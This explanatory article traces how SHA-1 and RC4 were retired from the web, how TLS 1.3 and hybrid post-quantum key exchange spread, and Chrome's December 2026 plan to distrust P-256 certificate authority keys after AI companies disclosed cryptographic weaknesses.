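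In March 2018, 39.9% of the fingerprints in the traffic still offered RC4. Each fingerprint counts once, however often it appears, so this figure measures the variety of old software, not the amount of traffic it produced.

### SHA-1 and the competition problem

An operator could switch off RC4 or SSL 3 by editing a settings file, but removing SHA-1 required a new certificate, so certificate authorities had to change too.

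SHA-1 produces 160-bit hashes, and finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 cryptographers described a method that needed 2^69 attempts, about 2,000 times fewer. The security writer Bruce Schneier put this just at the edge of what was feasible, according to TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA 1 collision attack* (2017). No one published an actual collision until 2017.

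The official advice changed sooner. NIST, the US standards agency, deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). Also in 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, recommended that authorities move to SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions, but most kept using SHA-1.

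In August 2014 Chromium's developers explained why certificate authorities (CAs) still issued SHA-1 certificates. The CAs did not think the risk was great enough to act on, partly because one that refused to issue them was "just giving customers to any other CA that will". Some customers had equipment that could not read newer certificates, and they would buy from any CA that still sold SHA-1 ones. A CA that stopped alone would lose that business without making the web any safer, because browsers would still trust its competitors' SHA-1 certificates.

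A growing share of certificates used SHA-1 and would still be valid in 2016. They made up 9.6% of all the certificates Google had logged from 2012 to 2013, and 14% once it added those from 2014. About a dozen companies had issued 92% of these long-lived certificates, so a rule binding those companies would cover nearly all of them.

In November 2013, Microsoft told certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016 and said that Windows would reject them from January 2017. But Microsoft kept the right to change the dates, and Chromium's developers complained that, as a result, the authorities did not take the deadlines seriously.

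### Chrome's graded warnings

Google decided to warn Chrome users about sites with SHA-1 certificates before the deadline. Under the plan in the Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), the warnings would grow stronger with each new version of the browser and would depend on when the site's certificate expired.

| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (from November 2014) | Chrome 40 (after the holidays) | Chrome 41 (2015) |
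|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2016 | None | None | Lock with yellow triangle |
| June–December 2016 | None | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page, as for an unencrypted site | Lock with red X, "https" crossed out |

These warnings didn't stop anyone from opening a site, but they embarrassed its owner, who could avoid them by moving to SHA-2 or by accepting a SHA-1 certificate that expired before 2016. Certificate authorities also had less commercial reason to offer three-year SHA-1 certificates, which now looked broken in Chrome.

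Several people from the industry objected when Chromium's developers first circulated the idea. One pointed out that in a collision attack, the attacker must prepare both versions of a certificate before the authority signs it. If authorities stopped signing with SHA-1 in 2016, this person argued, the certificates already in use would be safe, and warning people about them would achieve nothing. The developers answered that a browser cannot tell when an authority really signed a certificate. The authority fills in the date itself, and some had filled in false ones.

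Others said site owners needed more time. The developers replied that some authorities had been arguing for 2020 or later, and that any delay would lead to the same argument again. Still, the final plan was gentler than the August draft, which would have immediately marked certificates valid into 2017 as insecure.

In October 2014 the certificate authorities accepted a common deadline. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) records 27 votes in favour and one against, from SECOM Trust Systems of Japan. The text Wilson circulated before the vote (*Ballot 118*, 2014) prohibited new SHA-1 certificates for websites from 1 January 2016. The common deadline dealt with the competition problem because customers could no longer go to a rival for a SHA-1 certificate that their own authority refused to sell.

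One clause was weaker, saying only that authorities "should not" issue SHA-1 certificates that lasted beyond 1 January 2017. Microsoft's policy said "must not", but Yiu (2014) explained in *Ballot 118* that the clause was softened because some authorities might need more time.

### How fast the certificates disappeared

The plan seemed at first to have failed. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) reports that in February 2014 more than 256,000 SHA-1 certificates were valid beyond the January 2017 deadline. The number was roughly the same in October 2015, after Chrome had spent months marking sites that used such certificates with a red cross.

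The total doesn't show that authorities had almost stopped selling SHA-1 certificates that ran past the deadline. Over 120,000 of the SHA-1 certificates in use that October dated from 2015, but only 3,900 of those ran past the deadline, so nearly all the certificates that did were at least nine months old. This is the change we would expect if the warnings worked on new sales. The warnings did much less to make owners replace certificates that still worked.

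The Heartbleed bug, which was unrelated to SHA-1, exposed around half a million certificates to possible key theft. Many certificate authorities were already issuing replacements with SHA-2, and Netcraft credits them with a significant boost to SHA-2's use. SHA-2 overtook SHA-1 in May 2015, so some of the shift that followed Chrome's announcement would have happened without the announcement.

The later counts show a steep decline, though they measure different things:

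| Date | Count | SHA-1 share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Popular HTTPS sites | Almost one-third |
| End of 2015 | Popular HTTPS sites | About 15% |
| May 2016 | Firefox traffic | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | Firefox traffic | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | Certificates found online | 2.5% |
| Around the end of 2016 | Firefox 50 connections | 0.09% |

The figures for popular sites come from CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff*, and the 2.5% from AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) gives the May and October traffic figures, which imply a half-life of two to three months. The last figure is from Mozilla's record of its rollout, which also mentions about 300,000 servers still using publicly trusted SHA-1 certificates. Many of these servers belonged to payment systems that no browser visited.

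Help Net Security's *Final warning* quotes Venafi, a security company, as finding SHA-1 on 35% of websites in November 2016, far more than other counts found. The figure is hard to reconcile with those counts because 15% of popular sites had used SHA-1 a year earlier, and certificate authorities had issued almost no new SHA-1 certificates since. Venafi may have included neglected sites or certificates that browsers would have rejected anyway.

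The ban on new SHA-1 certificates probably caused most of the move away from SHA-1 in 2016. From January, an owner whose SHA-1 certificate expired could only replace it with one that used a stronger hash function.

### Old phones, payment terminals and private networks

Dropping MD5 had cut off almost nobody, but SHA-2 did not work on Windows XP before its third service pack or on many older Android phones. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, estimated in December 2015 that 1.69% of browsers, used by more than 37 million people, could not read SHA-2 certificates. The share was 0.74% in the United States, 6.08% in China and over 5% in Cameroon and Yemen.

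Some people who wanted to update could not. When Mozilla moved its own website to SHA-2, Firefox downloads dropped because people with old browsers could no longer reach the page where they could get a new one.

Prince proposed that websites serve SHA-2 certificates to browsers that supported them and SHA-1 certificates to the rest. Cloudflare did this for its paying customers, and Facebook and Alibaba did it on many of their sites. Because new SHA-1 certificates would soon be unavailable, Prince also proposed a special class of SHA-1 certificates for websites that could show they served SHA-2 certificates to modern browsers. Facebook and Twitter backed the proposal, but the ban took effect without it.

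The main argument against exceptions was that every extra SHA-1 signature gave an attacker another chance to obtain one that also fit a forged certificate. A forgery would threaten everyone whose browser still accepted SHA-1, including visitors to sites that had already switched. In October 2015 Symantec proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016 for a few very large customers. New research then put the cost of a collision at $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, about a tenth of earlier estimates, and Symantec withdrew the proposal.

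In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay found that it had forgotten to renew some SHA-1 certificates before the ban. According to *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016), Worldpay needed nine certificates within days or more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working. Mozilla allowed an exception on condition that Symantec published the certificates, limited them to 90 days and made sure Firefox treated them as revoked.

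Andrew Ayer, who took part in the public discussion, objected that exceptions would teach companies to ignore deadlines. Another participant thought nine certificates hardly mattered after the large number that certificate authorities had issued in the last weeks of 2015. Ayer's prediction proved accurate. By October another processor, First Data, was asking for an exception, and when Mozilla offered one only until the end of December, the company pointed to the longer extensions its competitors had received. Coclin (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, passed on First Data's complaint that the date fell in the busiest season for gift returns.

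First Data had difficulty updating the terminals because other companies made, sold and maintained most of them. Markham (2016) noted in *SHA-1 exception request* that First Data had updated the systems it controlled. To get the rest updated, it planned to switch to SHA-2 for short periods at varying times, so that payments from outdated terminals would briefly fail and their owners would notice. *SHA-1 exception request* (CA/Browser Forum, 2016) describes the plan but does not report how well it worked.

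Chrome and Firefox made exceptions for companies that issued certificates for their own networks. In *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, Whalley (2016) promised them a setting that would keep SHA-1 working until the first Chrome release after 1 January 2019, about two years longer than on the public web. Firefox continued to accept SHA-1 by default from any authority that the user had added by hand. An earlier Firefox restriction had caused trouble in January 2016 for people behind office security devices that intercept traffic, so Mozilla tested about 2.8 million Firefox connections that December before trying again.

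### Rejection, then a public collision

Chrome 56 stopped trusting public SHA-1 certificates at the end of January 2017. Firefox began banning them for a growing share of its users the same month. Microsoft planned to follow in February and Apple in the spring.

On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method took roughly 2^63 attempts and was more than 100,000 times faster than brute force. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017), posted the same day, said that an update would extend the SHA-1 ban to all Firefox users the next day and that the ban would affect well under 0.1% of web traffic. A developer noted in Mozilla's bug tracker that some copies of Firefox did not receive that kind of update and would change only when their owners installed the next version.

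CWI (2017) announced the SHA-1 collision with the line "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". That is a little harsh on Chrome, which had rejected SHA-1 a few weeks earlier. Chrome had done worse with MD5, which it still accepted for three years after researchers used it to forge a working certificate authority. But the SHA-1 margin was small and depended on when the researchers chose to publish. Cost estimates from 2015 suggest that a well-funded attacker could have produced a collision while every major browser still accepted SHA-1.

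Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 about twelve years after the 2005 attack on it. The wait for MD5 was about seven years from 2004, but researchers had produced actual MD5 collisions that year, while the 2005 attack on SHA-1 was only theoretical. Almost all of the visible progress on SHA-1 came after November 2013, when Microsoft first named a date for dropping it.

SHA-1 survived for another nine years in places that ordinary visitors never see. Authorities could still use it to sign their responses when browsers checked whether a certificate had been revoked, until CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC053* (2022) ended this. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) dealt with the remaining SHA-1 signatures, which were on revocation lists and some old intermediate authorities' certificates. All 26 authorities and all four browser makers that voted in January 2026 supported it. Zacharopoulos's *Revocation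 of SHA-1 subCAs* (2026) explains that authorities had to revoke the old intermediate certificates before 15 September 2026. The rules still permit SHA-1 to label which authority issued a certificate, since this involves no signature.

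## 2018 to mid-2026: new encryption switched on by a few large companies

Browser makers took years to remove RC4 and SHA-1, but recent additions to web encryption have spread much faster. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast three of these additions spread, counting from the date each became a standard.

| New method | Became a standard | Time elapsed | Share reached |
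|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | Nearly five years | 15% |
| TLS 1.3 | August 2018 | Two years and four months | Nearly 48% |
| Post-quantum key exchange | August 2024 | About one year and three months | 47.37% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. The post-quantum figure is the share of popular websites, excluding those that could not use TLS 1.3, that chose the new method when the researchers' program offered it. The study labels the other two figures "deployment" and "adoption" but does not specify whether they count websites or connections. The TLS 1.2 figure is probably a share of servers, since it is close to the 18% that SSL Labs found in September 2013.

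The adoption rate also depends on what is counted. *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) measured adoption fifteen months after TLS 1.3 became a standard. About 30% of popular domains supported it, but only about 10% of all .com, .net and .org domains did, and about 20% of monitored connections used it.

Counting from the standard's publication also leaves out years of preparation. About a tenth of popular domains had switched on draft versions of TLS 1.3 by late 2017, and Google began testing post-quantum key exchange in 2016. Still, TLS 1.2 spread so much more slowly than its successors that differences in counting can't explain the whole gap.

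### How TLS 1.3 spread

A new version of TLS works only if both ends of a connection support it, so browser makers and server operators can each wait for the other to adopt it first. Chrome added support for TLS 1.2 five years after it became a standard.

Some companies that adopted TLS 1.3 controlled both ends of the connection. Facebook ran its own servers and wrote the apps that connected to them, including WhatsApp and Instagram, so it could test drafts of the protocol without waiting for anyone. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) cites Facebook's report that TLS 1.3 carried more than half of its internet traffic by August 2018, the month the standard came out. Google had a similar advantage with Chrome, Android and its own websites. Most Android apps use the system's encryption settings, so when Android 10 made TLS 1.3 the default in 2019, those apps got it without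 any work by their developers.

Cloudflare controlled only the server end, but for a very large number of websites. It switched on TLS 1.3 for customers in September 2016, and Firefox and Chrome began trials a few months later. In the 2019 study, Cloudflare accounted for most of the domains that supported TLS 1.3, while Facebook and Google accounted for most of the connections that used it.

Large companies could switch to TLS 1.3 quickly, but some didn't. Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba still lacked support in late 2019. The companies that switched early also had a commercial reason to do so, because pages load sooner when a connection takes fewer messages to set up, as it does with TLS 1.3. No newly discovered attack forced the change, whereas Holz and colleagues attribute the eventual adoption of TLS 1.2 to severe attacks on older versions.

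The main obstacle was that some servers, and some network devices between browsers and servers, dropped any connection that used an unfamiliar version number, so Firefox and Chrome had to suspend their trials of TLS 1.3. The protocol's designers solved this by having the browser give its version as 1.2 in the usual place and list the versions it really supports in a separate field, which older equipment ignores.

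### What post-quantum key exchange protects

Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a secret key over a network that other people can watch. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when such a machine exists, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Post-quantum key exchange relies on problems that no known quantum method can solve efficiently. NIST published its standard for this, ML-KEM, in August 2024 after an eight-year evaluation.

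Websites have adopted ML-KEM as part of a *hybrid*, in which the browser and server run both ML-KEM and an established method, X25519, then derive the key from the two results. An attacker has to break both. *Roadmap to Quantum Transition* (gHale, 2026) compares this to putting two padlocks on a door. ML-KEM protects against quantum computers, and X25519 limits the damage if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM.

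Certificates and their signatures are also vulnerable to quantum computers, but replacing them seemed less urgent. An attacker could record a conversation in 2026 and decrypt it with a quantum computer built in 2035, whereas a forged signature helps an attacker impersonate a website only while a connection is being set up.

### Who switched it on

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the same one million popular domains in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, making more than 2 billion connection attempts from 11 places around the world. Their program first offered each server every old, hybrid and purely post-quantum method and recorded which one the server selected. It then requested methods one at a time to find out which others the server would accept.

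The share of sites choosing the hybrid rose from 31.26% in July to 47.37% in November, but only to 49.22% by March. By the half-life measure used for patches, half the remaining sites would switch every 10 months at the first interval's rate and every six and a half years at the second's. Neither rate is a reliable forecast, because adoption jumps whenever a large company changes a default.

These percentages cover the 684,494 domains that completed a TLS 1.3 connection from every location in every round. Most of the other 315,506 could not be reached, but about 135,000 responded without completing one. If none of those 135,000 used the hybrid, the March share drops to about 41%. The choice of domain list made little difference, since two other lists of popular sites gave 52% and 53%.

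The researchers then estimated who managed each site's encryption, using clues such as its network address and certificate. Companies such as Cloudflare appeared to manage 61% of the sites, and owners appeared to manage 30%. The company-managed sites accounted for 94% of the sites using the hybrid, with Cloudflare and Fastly, another company that delivers websites, together accounting for nearly 70%. By these figures, about 76% of company-managed sites used the hybrid, compared with 7.5% of owner-managed ones.

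Owners already had access to the software, since OpenSSL, the library affected by Heartbleed, had included the new methods since April 2025. The hybrid added about a kilobyte of data in each direction but did not noticeably slow sites down, and the median change in connection time was zero. Most owners had not installed or enabled the new methods, while customers of the large providers got them automatically.

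### National timetables and national results

Several governments had set target dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, but countries with earlier dates did not have higher adoption. The table gives the target dates in force at the time of the study and the share of popular sites under each country's domain that chose the hybrid in March 2026.

| Country | Target date | Popular sites using the hybrid |
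|---|---|---|
| United States | 2035 | 57% |
| Australia | 2030 | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | 45% |
| India | 2035 | 40% |
| France | 2030 | 27% |
| Germany | 2030 | 16% |

Among the places studied, adoption averaged 32.4% where the target was 2030 or 2031 and 45.7% where it was later. This gap mostly reflects how many sites in each country use a large provider, so it isn't evidence that early deadlines slow adoption. Among sites behind Cloudflare, adoption was almost identical in the two groups, at 93.5% with early targets and 94.1% with later ones. Among owner-managed sites, it was slightly higher in the early group, at 9.6% against 8.4%.

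Governments had not done especially well with their own sites either. The hybrid reached 57% of government sites in Australia and 47% in the United Kingdom, but under 7% in Canada, Germany and India. In the worldwide sample, 68% of online shops used it, against 59% of financial sites, 51% of health sites and 38% of government sites. Medical and government records often need to stay secret for decades, so these are some of the sites where harvesting matters most.

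The study shows that government deadlines have contributed little to the progress so far. It is too early to conclude that they don't work, because the nearest deadline was still more than four years away, and many owners of SHA-1 certificates waited until the last year or two to replace them.

### Adding is easier than removing

In March 2026, all but two of the sites in the study that supported hybrid post-quantum key exchange chose it when offered it, and no site that had adopted it had gone back. By contrast, many servers kept accepting SSL 3 long after traffic had stopped using it.

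A company can switch on a new encryption method for all its customers at once with little risk of complaints, because newer browsers use it and older ones connect as before. Switching off an old method cuts off anyone who still depends on it, so the company has to expect some complaints.

Nearly all the sites that added post-quantum key exchange also kept the older kind. In the study's speed tests, 328,290 sites completed connections both with the hybrid and with X25519 alone, about 97% of the number using the hybrid in March. This is tolerable for recorded traffic because visitors with up-to-date browsers are protected even if the server accepts the older key exchange from others, though visitors with older browsers get no post-quantum protection.

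Signatures are harder to fix because, as with MD5 and SHA-1, a website that replaced its own certificate would still be exposed to forgeries until browsers refused the old kind. The researchers found no site using post-quantum signatures, so in March 2026 the replacement of signatures had not visibly begun on the public web.

Old versions of TLS can stay in use for years after they are deprecated. The internet's standards body formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021, but in the 2026 study, 18.0% of the company-managed sites that used the hybrid still accepted at least one of them, compared with 14.7% of similar sites that did not use it. Large providers apparently keep the old versions available so that their customers' sites work for everyone. Among owner-managed sites, the figures were 10.5% with the hybrid and 11.9% without it, perhaps because an owner who deliberately enables a new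 method also reviews the old ones.

*Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026) reaches a similar figure by examining settings files from public code repositories rather than contacting servers. The files were for Nginx, a widely used web server program. Of 5,982 configurations with encryption switched on, 21.8% allowed TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Among those that listed their ciphers, 37.6% included a weak one, such as RC4. Only four configurations named the post-quantum hybrid, though most left that choice to the encryption library. This is weaker evidence about live websites, because about a third of the files came from archived or inactive projects and 42.6% of the configurations had names that suggested templates or tests.

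Old encryption methods do eventually fall out of use. About ten years after browsers dropped RC4, Wickramasinghe and colleagues found it on none of the company-managed sites they sampled and almost none of the owner-managed ones.

### The official timetable

The US government's plan allows much more time for removing the old encryption methods than large companies needed to add the new one. NIST published the final version on 27 October 2026 as Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods, including RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size, after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated method at their own risk. NIST will disallow the methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography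 After 2035* (2026).

A June 2026 executive order set earlier dates for the federal government's most sensitive systems. Cooley's *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities* (2026) describes these dates and two related requirements.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | NIST completes a trial migration on some of its own systems |
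| End of 2030 | Sensitive federal systems use post-quantum key exchange |
| End of 2030 | Federal contractors comply with post-quantum standards, under a rule the government has yet to propose |
| End of 2031 | Sensitive federal systems use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the vulnerable methods |

The final date is more than eleven years after NIST published the replacements, which is in line with earlier cryptographic transitions. NIST notes that those took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). Much of the time is spent on parts a website operator never sees, such as security hardware and products that their makers have to update first. NIST wrote that the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

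NIST's rules bind federal agencies and affect their suppliers, but they cannot make an ordinary website drop an old encryption method. Browser makers and large providers have the power to force that change, and some plan to move sooner. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to finish their own migrations by 2029.

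The timetable soon looked slow. On 3 December 2026, five weeks after publishing it, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. That same month, certificate authorities were given a hundred days to replace their keys.

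## December 2026: a hundred days to replace certificate authority keys

On 3 December 2026, Google announced a plan in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) for Chrome to stop trusting P-256 keys, a common type of certificate authority key, from 15 March 2027, 102 days later. By contrast, website owners had more than three years' notice before browsers rejected SHA-1. Nobody will know before the spring whether the new plan worked.

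Many authorities sign certificates with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. P-256 is a standard curve with 256-bit keys, and P-384 is a larger one.

### What the government and the AI companies disclosed

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and sets encryption rules for classified systems, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

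The same day, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), is more alarmed in tone and refers to a "significant threat". But the NSA groups the discoveries with the older worry about quantum computers, and notes that adversaries are already harvesting encrypted data.

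The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for these systems. It did not describe any of them as broken, and it suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The guidance accepts P-384 for now and leaves out P-256 (Hurst, 2026, *Where else does P-256 live?*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move that day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

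Google's announcement followed a day later. It mentions "increased urgency" but does not connect the deadline to the AI companies' findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), published on 6 December, treats the statement as a strong sign that no disaster is imminent.

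The findings remain unpublished. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and neither they nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how long the flaw was known before the warning or whether 102 days is fast enough.

Secrecy makes the fix harder for the people who have to carry it out. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and may knock important systems offline. He also complains that NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December, although it promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. The timetable in force was much slower than Chrome's. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) lists a rule that new national security systems must support post-quantum methods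 from 1 January 2027, but older equipment can stay in use until the end of 2030.

### What Chrome will check

Under the new rule, Chrome will reject a site's certificate if any authority certificate in the chain above it has a P-256 key, including the root certificate on the browser's list. Visitors will see a full-page warning instead of the site.

*Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026) details Google's notice to certificate authorities. The rule takes effect at midnight UTC in Chrome 164 and later versions. It covers roots, the intermediate certificates below them, and cross-certificates, which link one authority's key to another authority's root. It applies whatever the issue date, so an authority can't evade it by backdating a certificate, as some did with SHA-1.

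Chrome will not check the site's own key, so a site with a P-256 key will keep working if every authority above it uses a different type of key. The rule also exempts private authorities, which organisations add to Chrome themselves for use on their own networks.

It makes sense to start with the authorities because an attacker who can forge an authority's signature can impersonate any website, while a stolen site key endangers only that site. There are also only a few hundred authority certificates to replace. Google urges site owners to replace their P-256 keys and switch on post-quantum key exchange, but has set no date for either. It warns that further changes may come, possibly with less time to prepare.

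As with SHA-1, a site that switches early is still exposed to forgeries until browsers refuse the old kind of key. Chrome users therefore aren't protected until 15 March, and then only if their copy is up to date.

Other browser makers have promised less. Cornelißen reports that Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows from 23 February and in Edge from 15 March, but describes no similar Microsoft rule for intermediates. Mozilla wants to talk to the affected authorities before setting a date for Firefox. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) groups the two browser makers together, though only Google had a deadline on 5 December.

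### Who has to replace their keys

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, counted the affected certificates. The public database of authorities does not list key types, so he downloaded the certificates and read their keys. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), he reports that 340 of the authority certificates Chrome trusts for websites have P-256 keys, and that they belong to eight of the 43 owners in Chrome's program. Google counted about 330 intermediates and three roots.

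Hurst then used public logs of issued certificates to see how many websites depend on these authorities. About 23% of all unexpired certificates had a P-256 authority in their chain. Google estimates the share at about 25%.

| Owner | Share of all unexpired certificates that use its P-256 chains | P-256 intermediates | Intermediates on larger curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 | 0 |
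| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 | 48 |
| Five other owners together | Under 0.1% | 76 | 90 |

Three certificate authority owners account for nearly all of the affected websites. One Google intermediate, WE1, issued 65% of the affected certificates, and three other intermediates issued another 33%. Moving the customers of these four would address about 98% of the affected certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, already uses P-384 or RSA, an older signature method that does not involve elliptic curves.

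Google's certificate authority had chosen P-256 for speed. P-256 signatures are shorter than P-384 signatures and browsers can check them faster, which adds up over billions of connections. Hurst writes that the larger curve seemed to offer no benefit, because everyone expected a quantum computer to break both at about the same time. Google's certificate authority now has the most work to do under Chrome's rule, in weeks when many companies avoid changing their systems.

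### Why a hundred days may be enough

Over 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, according to Google's notice, so their owners would have needed new ones by March even if Chrome had done nothing. The authorities have to make sure the replacements come from a different chain.

This would have been impossible a decade earlier, when certificates lasted for years. Browser makers and the CA/Browser Forum have repeatedly cut the maximum lifetime. The last three rows follow a schedule the forum adopted in April 2025. The right-hand column shows the share of certificates that would expire within 102 days if every certificate had the maximum lifetime and authorities issued them at a steady rate.

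| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Would expire within 102 days |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | 6% |
| April 2015 | 39 months | 9% |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 12% |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 26% |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 51% |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100% |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 100% |

The next cut falls on the same day as Chrome's deadline. The figure for the affected certificates is better than the 51% in the table because most were probably issued for much less than 200 days. Many authorities with automated issuance use a 90-day lifetime.

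Expiry also limits how long a site can stay on the old chain, because a forgotten certificate eventually stops working. If an authority moves all new certificates to another chain on one day, the number on the old chain falls steadily and reaches zero when the last old certificate expires. Software has no such limit, and a forgotten server can run a vulnerable version for years, which is why some servers remained vulnerable to Heartbleed long after it was disclosed.

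That puts the real deadline for authorities well before March. A 90-day certificate issued from a P-256 chain after 15 December would not yet have expired when Chrome's rule took effect, and Chrome would reject it. Authorities have some slack because renewal programs usually replace a 90-day certificate about 30 days early, so most customers of an authority that switched by mid-January should still renew in time.

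Automated renewal makes this practical for millions of sites. A program on the server requests a new certificate from the authority, proves it controls the web address and installs the result. If the authority has changed its chain, the program normally installs the new intermediate certificate too. Hurst expects most site owners not to notice the change.

The authorities also need another chain ready to use. SSL.com has 48 intermediates on larger curves, so much of its work is moving customers to keys that browsers already trust. Google Trust Services has none, but it has an RSA chain, which it now recommends to customers, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). An authority without a suitable intermediate can create one and sign it with an existing root. Replacing a root takes much longer because browser and operating system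 makers must add the new one to their lists, but only three roots have P-256 keys.

Some sites could still break if their automated renewal programs keep requesting certificates from the old chain. Some apps accept only one particular intermediate, a practice called pinning, and will stop connecting when the authority changes it. Cornelißen also warns about certificates that a hosting company chooses and installs for its customers, who may not know which authority they depend on. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, relays Google's advice to check the key of every authority in the chain and ask the authority or host for a replacement if any key uses P-256.

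Google may also face requests for exceptions, as browser makers did over SHA-1. Fewer companies have a reason to ask now that certificates have shorter lifetimes, but equipment that can't accept a new certificate chain would present the same problem as the old payment terminals.

### P-256 outside the web

Chrome's rule doesn't help systems that don't use a browser, and many of them have no quick way to change. Hurst found that 16 of the 19 root certificates behind caller ID in the United States use P-256, as do 21 of the 24 unexpired roots for mobile driver's licences.

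Replacing certificates is sometimes easier than updating the equipment that relies on them, as with caller ID. The carrier that places a call signs a short message vouching for the number, and the carrier that receives the call checks the signature. P-256 signatures are the only kind the standard requires every carrier to support. Since September 2025, a carrier's certificate has been allowed to contain a P-384 key, but that key can't produce the signature other carriers expect. Before carriers could sign calls with P-384 keys, every carrier's equipment would have to support a second signature method. The P-256 root certificates do not expire until 2035 or later.

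The organisation that manages the top level of the internet's address system plans to generate its first P-256 key for that level on 30 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's deadline for dropping P-256. It made that plan before the December warnings and may change it.

### Post-quantum certificates

P-384 and RSA are temporary replacements, since a large quantum computer could break them too. Let's Encrypt hopes to offer certificates with post-quantum signatures in early February 2027. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gives this as an aim without a firm timetable, because the date also depends on browser makers and others. Google expects certificate authorities to have such certificates very early in 2027.

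Post-quantum signatures have been difficult to adopt because they are so large. A P-256 signature takes about 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the post-quantum method that Let's Encrypt has chosen, takes 2,420. Opening a secure page usually involves several signatures, so replacing each one would add a lot of data to every new connection.

The new format, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, avoids most of this. The authority hashes a batch of certificates, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that. A website can prove its certificate belongs to the batch by sending the hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a million certificates, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If a browser already has the signed final hash, the site doesn't need to send a separate signature from the authority.

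The new certificates can help meet Chrome's March deadline only if the browser and server both support them. Most owners will first move to an ordinary certificate from a P-384 or RSA chain and change again later.

### HAWK, a flaw with nothing to replace

Another cryptographic weakness found with AI in 2026 needed no deadline because it affected HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was still considering as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model worked out the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

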